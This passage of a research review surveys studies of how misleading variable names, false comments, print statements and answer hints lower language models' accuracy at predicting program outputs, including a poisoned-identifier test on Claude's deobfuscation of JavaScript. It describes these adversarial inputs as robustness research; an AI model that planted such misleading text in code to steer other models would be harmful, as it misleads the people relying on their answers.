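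This is the opposite of what one would expect if the models relied mainly on the meaning of names. A false name removes the true meaning and adds a wrong one, so it should do at least as much harm as a meaningless string. More likely, the models have trouble telling the symbols apart. `compute_max` is easy to distinguish from the names around it even when it is wrong. Strings built from the same few characters probably break into similar tokens, and a model that copies one incorrectly will then trace the wrong variable. Long random strings may cause similar errors, which would help explain Gemini 3's large drop after Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's renaming.

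Confusion between symbols can't be the whole explanation, though. Medical terms are fairly easy to tell apart, yet using them as names lowered scores on LiveCodeBench by an average of 9 points, nearly three times as much as false names did. On ClassEval, they lowered scores by less than 2 points.

The smaller differences are weak evidence because there are so few programs. One program accounts for about one point on LiveCodeBench and 2.7 points on ClassEval, which is more than Llama 4 Maverick's 2.3-point gain with placeholders. The result for look-alike names is more reliable because all four models lost accuracy on both problem sets, by up to 23.8 points.

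Meaningful names matter much more when the task is to say what a program is for. Le and colleagues also had the models summarise code, and used GPT-4o to grade the summaries. GPT-4o recognised one ClassEval program as a game of Minesweeper, but once the names were replaced, it described only updates to a grid. Its average score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, whereas its score on LiveCodeBench fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in LiveCodeBench have a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval, so renaming them removes less meaning.

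The pattern is reversed in output prediction, where placeholders lower scores by an average of 4 points on ClassEval and 7 on LiveCodeBench. If lost meaning were the main cause here too, scores should have fallen more on ClassEval, which has the more descriptive names.

### Old answers to new inputs

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names were helping models recall stored answers. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs for each program, chosen so that the correct output differed from the one in the original dataset. They then removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as True and False, because a model could easily give the old output by chance. A model that still gives the old output has probably recalled it instead of tracing the code.

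GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times on the original LiveCodeBench programs, 5 times after look-alike renaming and 2 times with false names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the corresponding counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on LiveCodeBench, but on ClassEval it did so twice with the original names and never after renaming.

These counts are small, but GPT-4o's fall from 13 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If names made no difference, renaming should have made old answers appear about as often as it made them disappear. The counts don't show how much of LiveCodeBench the model had memorised. Many of the benchmark's problems come from the same LeetCode tasks, so 13 old answers might reflect only a handful of memorised tasks. Some matches may also be ordinary mistakes, because a small tracing error could produce the old answer when the new input closely resembles the old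 one, although Le and colleagues call the probability of a chance match negligible. The test also doesn't show whether the function's name or its variables' names prompted the recall.

Recall also explains the accuracy results poorly. False names cut GPT-4o's old answers from 13 to 2 but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary inputs by only 0.6 points. With look-alike names, it gave more of the old answers than with false names, yet its accuracy fell by 14.2 points. DeepSeek V3 gave no old answers on LiveCodeBench, and look-alike names still lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. Some models evidently recall outputs, but something else must account for most of the accuracy lost with look-alike names.

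Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as a benchmark, ClassEval-Obf, which they present as a more reliable test of execution reasoning. Their main evidence is that most models' scores on it are within 3% to 7% of their scores on the original classes. This small gap shows that the models cope fairly well with renaming, but not that the renamed version measures reasoning better, especially since look-alike names may add a copying problem that has little to do with following a program. The case for ClassEval-Obf depends more on the memorisation test, but the clearest effects in that test were on LiveCodeBench, a different benchmark.

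### Names borrowed from another program

Unlike look-alike strings, which can make code hard to trace, names taken from another program can suggest a particular wrong answer. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested such names in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They put the names from one program into another, then asked models to choose between a description of the altered program and a description of the program that had supplied the names.

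Three of the four models chose the correct description about 99% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but only 73% to 79% of the time with borrowed names. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 92.8% with the original names to 81.4% with placeholders and 52.4% with borrowed names, which is close to guessing. The borrowed names therefore drew the models towards the wrong description, beyond any effect of losing the original names.

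Borrowed names also made code completion less accurate. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly completed 86.2% of partly written functions with their original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with borrowed names. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

Shen and colleagues then tested a task in which names should matter less. They selected 317 variables whose type, such as string or list, a reader could work out from the nearby code, and asked three models to name the type. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a name that suggested a different type changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Shen and colleagues conclude that names have less influence when the nearby code is enough to determine the answer. That's plausible, but this experiment changed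 only one variable's name, while the others replaced nearly all the local names, so the effect may be weaker partly because the change was smaller.

Output prediction also depends only on the code, yet small models follow false names and comments when doing it. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python programs whose names or comments matched the code. They made two conflicting versions of each, one with a small change to the wording (such as "odd" for "even") and one with a small change to the code. Four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the outputs. Conflicts significantly reduced accuracy, and all four models often gave the answer that the misleading words implied. The researchers kept only examples that produced a conflict in at least one of the models, so such errors would probably be less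 common on ordinary programs.

They also used activation patching to look for the source of these errors inside the models. In this technique, a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from its run on one version of a program into its run on another, then checks whether the preferred answer changes. Copying had the largest effect at the changed words in the early layers, at a few later tokens in the middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in the final layers. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because it shows that information from the changed words helped cause the change in the answer.

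### Students and small models

False names might mislead people too, in which case these errors wouldn't be peculiar to language models. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small open models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. The tasks used 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and both groups had to predict outputs. These are the results in per cent for the students and for the only two models that scored above 16% on the original code:

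| Group or model | Original | Uninformative names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

Both models were about as accurate with uninformative names as with the original ones, but false names lowered their accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points. Much of that drop came from the ten JavaScript functions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 58% to 38% on those and from 70% to 65% on the Python functions.

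The experts in the table did better with false names than with the original code, and Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experienced programmers rely on structure more than on names. No model showed the same improvement. But these experts were undergraduates who reported their own level of experience, and the percentages are consistent with 17 correct answers out of 42 on the original code and 15 out of 27 with false names, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The students' results as a whole give little sign that false names harmed them more than uninformative ones did, and in this they differ from the two stronger models.

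Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also asked whether false names make models confidently wrong. On a second set of 50 programs, false names raised the models' average confidence in wrong answers for 24 programs and lowered it for 26, compared with uninformative names. Highly confident errors were most common when the new names were far from the originals in meaning and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on the names. They made up 8 of 80 answers (10%) in that case, compared with 10 of 202 (about 5%) when both factors were low. With so few errors, the evidence for this combined effect is weak.

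### Correct comments beside wrong names

A model can keep a wrong name even when it understands the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make scrambled JavaScript readable again. The program simulated a graph whose points push one another apart. Before scrambling it, Guzmán Lorenzo renamed the repulsion force `attraction` and the damping factor `amplification`. The scrambling tool stored these names in an encoded table, which Claude had to decode.

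Claude kept the wrong names in its reconstructed code in all 12 runs of a test with four prompts. Three of the prompts, used in nine runs, told it to check the names, and one of those three warned that the table might be adversarial. In a separate count, 15 of 17 runs with wrong names also contained a correct description. For example, Claude might write `attraction` in the code and explain in a comment beside it that the value set the strength of repulsion.

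Changing the task worked better than asking for checks. When Guzmán Lorenzo told Claude to write a fresh implementation, `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. With a second program, which searched for a path through a grid, Claude kept the wrong names in all five ordinary runs and used correct ones in all five fresh implementations.

A model that keeps a misleading name has not necessarily misunderstood the code. Someone who asks for scrambled code to be restored may want the decoded names kept, since they are the closest available evidence of the original wording. Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges this reading. It is also consistent with another result, in which Claude kept `combustion` as a name for the repulsion force in all five runs, although the word has nothing to do with the simulation. But when all the replacement names came from engineering, Claude corrected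 them every time, perhaps because it recognised that, as a set, they belonged to a different subject.

The evidence comes from two programs and almost entirely from one model. Guzmán Lorenzo alone judged whether the comments were correct, knowing which names were wrong. Still, the combination of wrong names and correct comments matters for interpreting other experiments, because it shows that a model can repeat a misleading name without being misled about the calculation. The names in a model's answer are therefore a poor guide to whether it has identified the calculation correctly.

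### What models record about a variable

If models can infer what a variable does without a helpful name, their internal states should contain some trace of this. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for such a trace using eleven roles that a variable can play. In `minimumCost`, for example, `i` is a "stepper", which moves through a predictable sequence, and `ans` is a "gatherer", which accumulates values. A variable's role depends on how the program uses it, not on its name.

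Vasson and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect each role in five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how often a probe scored a variable with the role higher than a similar variable without it. The probes averaged about 91%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then gave the variables neutral names. On the programs used for this test, the probes' average fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to around 88%. A classifier that saw only the variable's name fell from 60% to 49%, no better than guessing. The models' internal states therefore contain information about a variable's role that doesn't come from its own name. Some of it may come from the surrounding names and comments, which the experiment left unchanged.

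The probes are less reliable than these percentages suggest. Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable no longer played its original role. The probes usually gave the edited version a lower score, but at the normal cut-off they still classified the variable as having its old role in about 70% of cases. They may partly be detecting code that resembles a role's usual setting. There is also little evidence that the models use this information in a way that researchers can control. When Vasson and colleagues removed the internal features linked to particular roles, the models often stopped writing code with those roles, but the resulting programs rarely passed their tests.

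Even so, these results make it less likely that renaming prevents models from representing what a variable does. A model could correctly represent what `ans` does and still lose accuracy because it confuses the variable with another one, or because a false name affects its output more than the information it derived from the code does.

### Which function of names matters most

Why names matter seems to depend on the task and on how the model responds. Their meaning clearly matters for summarising code and matching it to descriptions, where a good name often contains part of the answer. Meaning can also mislead small models that predict outputs. For the larger models that wrote out their steps, distinct names seem to matter more than meaningful ones, because look-alike names hurt their performance more than false names did. The only direct evidence that models retrieve memorised code is a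 few dozen old answers, mostly on LiveCodeBench. Retrieval is still a good candidate to explain part of the larger drop that CodeCrash found on that set, where the models had to answer immediately.

A cleaner experiment would use programs written after a model's training, so that the model has no memorised solutions to retrieve. It would replace the names with short, unrelated words such as `plum` and `fork`, which remove the original meaning but keep the variables easy to tell apart. Comparing these names with look-alike names on the same programs would show how much of the performance loss comes from confusing one symbol with another. Running the same comparison on old LeetCode problems would then help estimate how much recall adds.

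## Experiments that add misleading comments, print statements and hints

A comment can describe what a program does more explicitly than a variable's name can, and the description may be false. Lam and colleagues added three kinds of false text to the CodeCrash programs: generic comments, print statements containing similar sentences, and hints about the answer. When the 17 models answered directly, their accuracy fell by an average of 13.47 percentage points with the comments, 13.28 with the print statements and 11.11 with the hints. The comments alone lowered accuracy almost as much as all the structural changes combined (14.04 points).

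### Writing the false text

For the generic comments, Lam and colleagues asked GPT-4o for sentences that would fit almost any program and misrepresent part of it as useless. A typical comment for an assignment was "The '{variable}' variable is initialized but never populated", with a script filling in the real name. The researchers then selected by hand sentences that were generic and plainly contradicted working code. They kept 20 for each main kind of code element and five for each common operation on lists, sets and strings, such as `append` or `sort`. In all, the comments cover eight kinds of element, including function definitions, loops, conditions, assignments and return statements. In the worked example, each of the six lines of `minimumCost` gets a misleading comment.

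The researchers chose these sentences before a script matched them to programs, so a few may be true by accident. One CRUXEval function sets `b` to an empty string and never uses it, so a comment that calls `b` redundant would be correct. Such cases would make the measured effect slightly too small.

Some comments on return statements name a specific result, such as zero, an empty list or an empty dictionary. These resemble false answer hints, but their values are usually less plausible. CodeCrash's averages don't separate the effect of these comments from that of comments that call a loop or a variable useless.

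The print statements use sentences from the same pool. A simple script can strip comments from a program before a model reads it, but it can't safely strip print statements, because they are part of the code.

The false answer hints needed a different method because each had to suit one program. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code with its correct answer and asked for a wrong answer that still fitted the code's logic. They asked for moderate changes, such as adding or removing a list element. According to their conference slides, the wrong answer keeps the structure and type of the right one. After confirming that the answer was wrong, they placed it in a comment beside the function's definition or its return statement.

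### The same sentences as comments and as print statements

A model might follow a false comment because it has learned that text after a `#` is a programmer's explanation of the code. If this were the main reason, the same sentences should do less harm inside print statements, where they are only text for the program to display. The average drops were almost identical:

| Added text | CRUXEval (points lost) | LiveCodeBench (points lost) | Both sets (points lost) |
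|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading comments | 11.98 | 15.96 | 13.47 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.28 | 14.95 | 13.28 |
| False answer hints | 7.09 | 17.83 | 11.11 |

Nine of the 17 models lost more accuracy to print statements and eight lost more to comments, so the averages don't hide a large group of models that ignored print statements. Models that lost more accuracy to one also tended to lose more to the other, with a correlation of about 0.76 (1 would mean a perfect linear relationship). The misleading sentences themselves must therefore cause most of the loss, whether they appear in comments or print statements.

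It's less clear that the meaning of the added sentences causes the harm, because they also make a program much longer, as dead code does, and Lam and colleagues didn't test harmless text of the same length. Abdelsalam and colleagues controlled for length by using true and false wording with the same number of tokens, and their four small models still often followed the false wording.

### Which models follow hints

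False hints about the answer reduced all 17 models' accuracy more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to LiveCodeBench's more complex programs, arguing that models rely more on a hint when a program is too hard for them to work through.

That is plausible, but LiveCodeBench in its original form was only slightly harder for these models, which averaged 54.4% on it and 59.3% on CRUXEval. The type of answer may also matter. LeetCode functions often return a single number, and 3 looks as reasonable as 2 for `minimumCost`. CRUXEval's functions mostly handle strings, lists and dictionaries, and a false hint for one of these may contain a character or element that visibly doesn't belong. Comparing problems with the same type of output would show whether complexity still makes a difference.

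Models also differed greatly in which kind of false text affected them. These are some of the results on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Original (%) | Comments (points lost) | Print statements (points lost) | Hints (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.83 | 7.10 | 7.86 | 32.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.25 | 5.85 | 4.66 | 31.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.91 | 6.96 | 14.41 | 22.27 |
| GPT-4o | 64.51 | 18.79 | 15.66 | 17.19 |
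| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.78 | 28.04 | 23.17 | 20.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.97 | 34.24 | 33.19 | 12.87 |

Both Claude models lost almost no accuracy with generic comments but more than 30 points with hints, which for Haiku was over half of its original accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern, losing more with comments than with hints. Across all 17 models and both problem sets, the drops from comments and from hints were almost uncorrelated (−0.13), so "reliance on comments" is not a single trait.

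The Claude models may have produced these results because they judged how believable each comment was. Few functions map every input to zero, but many could return 3. A model that weighs plausibility would dismiss the generic comments and accept the hints. This doesn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash was misled far more by the less believable text.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest model was much less affected by comments than the smallest, but almost as affected by hints. The average drop from comments shrank from 21.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 9.0 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The drop from hints was 15.9 points for the smallest model and 14.4 for the largest, and smaller for the models in between.

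### Adding comments gradually

Lam and colleagues also varied the number of misleading comments on CRUXEval by adding one to each eligible piece of code with probability *p*, which they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The accuracy of the Qwen models in this experiment fell as *p* rose, with small irregularities, and fell faster for smaller models. At *p* = 1, the setting for the main results, Qwen2.5-7B lost 58% of its original accuracy and Qwen2.5-72B lost 17%.

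The steady decline is good evidence that the comments caused the drop, but it doesn't show that their effects add up. If only the comment on the return statement did harm, the average drop would still grow in proportion to *p*, because each program would receive that comment with probability *p*. Adding comments to one kind of code element at a time would show which comments do harm.

Lam and colleagues also counted the tokens written by two models that reasoned before answering. As comments accumulated, the output of Qwen2.5-72B, which was prompted to write out its steps, fell from 295 tokens per problem to 275. The output of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose 30%, from 1,391 to 1,814. The researchers suggest that the comments led Qwen2.5-72B to cut its analysis short, while QwQ-32B tried to resolve every contradiction between comments and code.

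QwQ-32B's token count rose mostly at high densities. It increased by 84 as *p* went from 0 to 0.5 and by 339 as *p* went from 0.5 to 1. Several comments that agree may be harder to dismiss than a single one, but the model answered each problem only once, so some of this difference may be noise.

### Why false comments helped with input prediction

When models answered directly, generic misleading comments raised accuracy on CRUXEval input prediction by an average of 2.24 points, and 14 of the 17 models improved. Print statements made almost no difference (+0.28 points).

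The gain arises because any valid input counts as correct. Lam and colleagues describe a function that takes a text and a string of symbols that serve as rules. The symbol `@` reverses the text, `~` capitalises it, and any other symbol removes the text's last character if the two match. GPT-4o had to find a text and rules that would make the function return 'HI~'. With the original code, it proposed the text 'hi~' and the rules '~@', overlooking that the reversal comes last and gives '~IH'. When comments described most of the operations as having no effect, GPT-4o looked for rules that would trigger none of them, and its answer was correct. For example, the text 'HI~' with an empty string of rules returns 'HI~'.

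GPT-4o still followed false comments, but in this task they led to an easy solution. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that models resist misleading text better when they predict inputs.

False hints did lower accuracy on this task. Hints from GPT-4o that named a wrong input, such as `# The function call is f('xbtofdeiequ')`, reduced it by 12.56 points on average, compared with 7.09 for output hints on the same 800 programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 27.08 points with input hints but only 7.00 with output hints. Models may be especially likely to accept a suggested input because it saves them from searching for one, although they could check it by tracing the program once, as they do in output prediction.

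### Newer models in TREAT

In October 2025, Gao, Li and colleagues, including Lam, reran the tests on newer models in *TREAT*. They took programs from the coding sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, replaced the functions' names, and then applied CodeCrash's edits. They tested output prediction on 16 models. Seven were reasoning models with internal reasoning switched on, and nine answered directly. The table gives each model's original accuracy, followed by the relative change in accuracy after each edit.

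| Model | Original (%) | Structural changes combined (%) | Comments (%) | Print statements (%) | Hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With internal reasoning** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.6 | −4.4 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| o4-mini | 99.0 | −0.5 | −13.6 | −1.5 | −6.8 |
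| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7 | −8.6 | −2.5 | −7.1 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6 | −2.5 | −27.6 | −10.8 | −8.4 |
| **Answering directly** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.6 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3 | −4.3 | −10.9 | −12.3 | −22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | −12.5 | −21.1 | −28.3 | −21.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.7 | −20.5 | −22.1 | −32.8 | −13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8 | −12.8 | −30.5 | −27.4 | −20.7 |
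| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | −23.7 | −16.1 | −33.9 | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.5 | −12.5 | −39.8 | −32.8 | −20.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.6 | −21.2 | −31.1 | −27.2 | −33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.5 | −18.9 | −25.0 | −37.1 | −42.4 |

GPT-5's results contradict Gao and colleagues' statement that all the models degraded substantially. The percentages are consistent with a set of 208 programs. If so, GPT-5 gave one more wrong answer with the hints than without them, and no more with the comments or print statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were nearly as steady. By late 2025, the best reasoning models could predict the output of short programs despite false comments.

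Misleading comments still hurt some reasoning models. Qwen3-235B lost 27.6% of its accuracy to them, although the much smaller Qwen3-32B lost only 4.9%. o4-mini lost 13.6% to comments but only 1.5% to print statements, so the position of a false sentence evidently affects some reasoning models. Lam and colleagues had also found this for the three reasoning models they tested. With direct answering, by contrast, comments and print statements were about equally harmful.

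Among the models that answered directly, newer ones were not reliably better. Comments reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy more than that of the older GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have overcome its predecessor's tendency to be misled by hints, but it may have written out some steps before answering. That would explain why its accuracy on the original programs was 28 points above its score in TREAT's general test of code reasoning, which combines input and output prediction. The difference was only 5 to 15 points for the other direct-answering models.

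No model appears in both groups of the table, so the difference between the groups could come from the models' quality or from the way they answered. GPT-5 might be as easy to mislead as GPT-4.1 if it had to answer immediately.

### Hedged hints about software versions

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, June 2026) tested a milder kind of false hint. The model has to decide whether a library version satisfies a version constraint, the rule by which a program declares which versions of the library it accepts. These constraints can be easy to misread. In Cargo, Rust's package manager, `>1` excludes version 1.0.5 because it means version 2.0.0 or later.

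For the experiment on hints, Chen and Liu selected 61 of their 240 questions, favouring those that models most often got wrong. They asked each one without a hint and with three kinds of hint: correct, incorrect and uninformative. The correct and incorrect hints were tentative, with wording such as "I think the answer is...". These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No hint | Uninformative hint | Correct hint | Incorrect hint |
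|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 75 | 93 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 72 | 97 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39 | 49 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 54 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 57 | 66 | 62 |

No model did worse with an incorrect hint than with no hint, and five did better. Chen and Liu conclude that models adopt correct hints and resist weak false ones. The two Claude models fit this conclusion well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fits it loosely. The three OpenAI models don't fit, because they improved by similar amounts whether the hint was right or wrong. Chen and Liu suggest that any hint may prompt a weaker model to check its work again. Chance may also have contributed, because models tend to score higher on a second attempt at questions selected for low scores. Each model answered each question once per condition, and one question is worth 1.6 points.

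These results look much better than CodeCrash's, but newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-4o. In CodeCrash, false hints lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 17 points, while in SemVerBench its score rose by 12 points with incorrect hints. The test conditions were also very different. Chen and Liu's hints expressed uncertainty, while CodeCrash put flat statements in the program, such as "The return value is 3". Chen and Liu also let the models write before giving a verdict, whereas CodeCrash's direct prompt allowed only the answer. Testing hedged and flat hints in the same programs would show how much the wording matters.

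### Whether comments deserve trust

Programmers write comments to explain code, and most comments are meant to be accurate, so a model that ignored them would lose useful information. Lam and colleagues nevertheless treat reliance on comments as a failure to reason about code.

Comments can also help models fix and write code. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), models trained on code without comments fixed more bugs when the test programs had comments. Models trained on commented code performed two to three times better when the test programs had comments than when they didn't. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), four small models received comments written by stronger models before writing a program. The comments helped only when they were correct, so the small models were using the information in them and not just benefiting from the format. The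 comparison between correct and incorrect comments is imperfect, because the stronger models wrote the incorrect ones for harder problems.

Shen and colleagues make a similar argument about names. Models should be expected to use cues that are usually informative, they argue, and the concern is whether models rely on a cue too heavily when it conflicts with the code. Human programmers use such cues too, and Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which misleading landmarks in code gave programmers a false first interpretation.

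Whether a model should trust a comment over its own answer depends on how accurate each is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of comments that state a return value are correct, and that a model's immediate prediction is correct 60% of the time, independently of the comment. The comment is right and the model wrong in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. When the two disagree, the model should prefer the comment. If the model can trace the code with 99% accuracy, the figures become about 1% and 5%, and it should prefer its own answer.

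On this view, models lost accuracy in CodeCrash because they followed false hints, although following hints would often work well on ordinary code. If so, models should follow hints less as they become better at tracing programs, which fits the small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It doesn't fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest original accuracy on LiveCodeBench under direct answering and also lost the most to hints.

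Errors caused by the generic comments are harder to excuse. In the density experiment, accuracy fell further as the number of comments grew. A careful reader should instead become more suspicious as the comments accumulate, because it would be strange to write a function with every line labelled useless.

Whether the comment or the code should prevail also depends on the task. Abdelsalam and colleagues note that neither can be assumed correct without outside evidence, since the comment may be out of date or the code may contain a bug. They also asked their four models to write unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the expected values. The models again often followed the misleading words, and the researchers scored correctness by what the code did. In practice, a test based on the comment might be more useful. If a comment describes a sum of even numbers but the code adds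 odd ones, a test for the even sum would expose the mistake.

Output prediction leaves no such doubt, because only the code determines the correct answer. Lam and colleagues give the model the code and a function call, and ask for the "exact output value" of that call. An answer taken from a false comment is therefore wrong, even if it was reasonable to trust the comment. Their prompt doesn't mention comments, but adding an instruction to ignore them made little difference when models answered directly.

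A programmer who noticed that `minimumCost` returned 2 when a comment gave the result as 3 would probably report both values, because the mismatch might indicate a bug. A model restricted to a direct answer could not report the mismatch, even if it detected it.

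## Accuracy and cost when models reason step by step

A model that must answer immediately has to give a value before it can trace even one pass through a loop. Lam and colleagues repeated their output-prediction tests with a prompt telling the model to execute the program step by step before answering. The prompt includes a solved example that traces the string 'hi' through a very short function in five numbered steps. In the published version of the study, the average relative drop in accuracy fell from 23.2% with direct answering to 13.8% with written steps. In their conference slides, they call the gains in robustness limited, which is fair for some of the edits but not for false answer hints.

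### What written steps protect against

The detailed averages for the 17 models come from an earlier version of the study, which puts the overall drop with written steps at 13.7%:

| Change | Relative drop, direct (%) | Relative drop, with steps (%) | Points lost, direct | Points lost, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural changes combined | 24.6 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| Misleading comments | 24.1 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
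| Misleading print statements | 23.6 | 19.6 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| False answer hints | 19.7 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |

The last column is calculated from each model's relative drop and its accuracy on the original programs. The overall figure weights structural changes at one half, hints at a quarter, and comments and print statements at an eighth each. Those weights reproduce the 23.2% for direct answering but give 13.2% for written steps, slightly below both published figures. This difference is too small to affect the comparison.

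Writing out steps raised models' average accuracy on the original programs from 57.5% to 77.6%, and this higher baseline alone makes the relative drops look smaller. In percentage points, print statements lowered accuracy slightly more when models wrote out their steps, while the drops from comments and structural changes shrank modestly. Only the drop from hints shrank a great deal in both relative terms and percentage points.

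Even so, the models were more accurate when they wrote out their steps. On code with misleading print statements, they averaged about 63% with steps and 44% without. The 63% is higher than their score when they answered directly on programs with no misleading text.

Print statements probably remain harmful because they are part of what the program does. A model that traces a program line by line can skip comments, but it has to process each print statement and often copies the false sentence into its own working. Lam and colleagues give much the same explanation, having found that models usually include print statements in their reasoning. For six of the 17 models, print statements caused a larger relative drop in accuracy with written steps than without them. Qwen2.5-14B's drop rose from 33% without written steps to 43% with them.

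False hints lost influence on all 17 models. A hint is most useful to a model that has no answer of its own, and by the end of a trace the model has one. Three models' results on LiveCodeBench show how large the change could be:

| Model | Way of answering | Original (%) | Misleading comments (%) | False answer hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 64.5 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | With steps | 94.4 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
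| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 67.8 | 39.7 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | With steps | 92.1 | 70.2 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Direct | 54.9 | 48.0 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | With steps | 90.4 | 85.4 | 82.7 |

Misleading hints lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 17 points when it answered directly, but had no effect when it wrote out its steps. Writing out the steps also let DeepSeek-V3 recover almost fully from hints, but misleading comments still lowered its accuracy by 22 points. It's odd that the comments did more harm, since they were vaguer and less believable than the hints. This may be because a hint concerns only the final value, while a comment on a loop or an assignment can mislead the model earlier in its trace.

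The benefit of written steps varied widely between models. GPT-4o's overall drop in accuracy shrank from 18.1% to 4.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 30.9% to 7.0%. Qwen2.5-14B's shrank only from 30.4% to 27.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's grew from 17.9% to 20.4%. Lam and colleagues conclude that stronger models gain most. This is broadly true, but the drop halved for Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than Qwen2.5-14B. Differences of a point or two mean little because each model answered each problem only once.

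Step-by-step reasoning helped less with input prediction. It raised average accuracy on the original CRUXEval programs from 61.3% to 71.4% and reduced the relative drop caused by false hints from 20.0% to 11.6%. The accidental benefit of misleading comments on this task shrank from 4.2% to 0.8%, perhaps because models that worked through the code needed the shortcut less. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost about a third of its accuracy to false hints with or without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt for this task asks for an input, so a model that already has one may answer without testing it.

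### Planning before writing code

When a model writes a program instead of predicting an output, its written steps are a plan, and the plan may be wrong. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planning helps small open models write Python functions. The models either wrote only code or wrote pseudocode first. The tasks were 210 hard algorithmic problems from MHPP and 298 problems from BigCodeBench, which is closer to everyday programming.

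Planning first didn't consistently help. CodeLlama-13B solved 17.1% of the MHPP problems without a plan and 8.1% with one. With a plan, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fell from 25.2% to 21.4% on MHPP but rose from 7.4% to 10.4% on BigCodeBench, changes of only eight or nine problems each. CodeLlama's loss was 19 problems, but it almost vanished when Liu and colleagues made the sampling more random (10.5% without a plan, 10.0% with one). They suggest that CodeLlama had no training in explicit reasoning and so treated its own plan as noise.

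Liu and colleagues then altered the task descriptions in seven ways, including swapping letters, substituting synonyms, and translating the text into another language and back. Neither way of answering was more robust overall. Planning helped models cope with changes in sentence structure but made them more sensitive to low-level noise such as typing errors. The prompts for altered descriptions also warned the model that the text might contain noise, so any difference from the results on the original descriptions could reflect the warning as well as the noise.

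One example from Liu and colleagues shows that a trivial change to a task description can change a model's plan. The task was to put jobs in order, given each job's start time and length. With the original description, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B planned to sort all the jobs by length in a priority queue. After some letters in the description changed case, it planned to simulate a clock and choose among the jobs that had already started. Liu and colleagues rightly present this as instability, but the altered description produced the better plan, because the original plan ignores start times. Neither program works as printed. The second program never removes a finished job from its list, so it would run forever.

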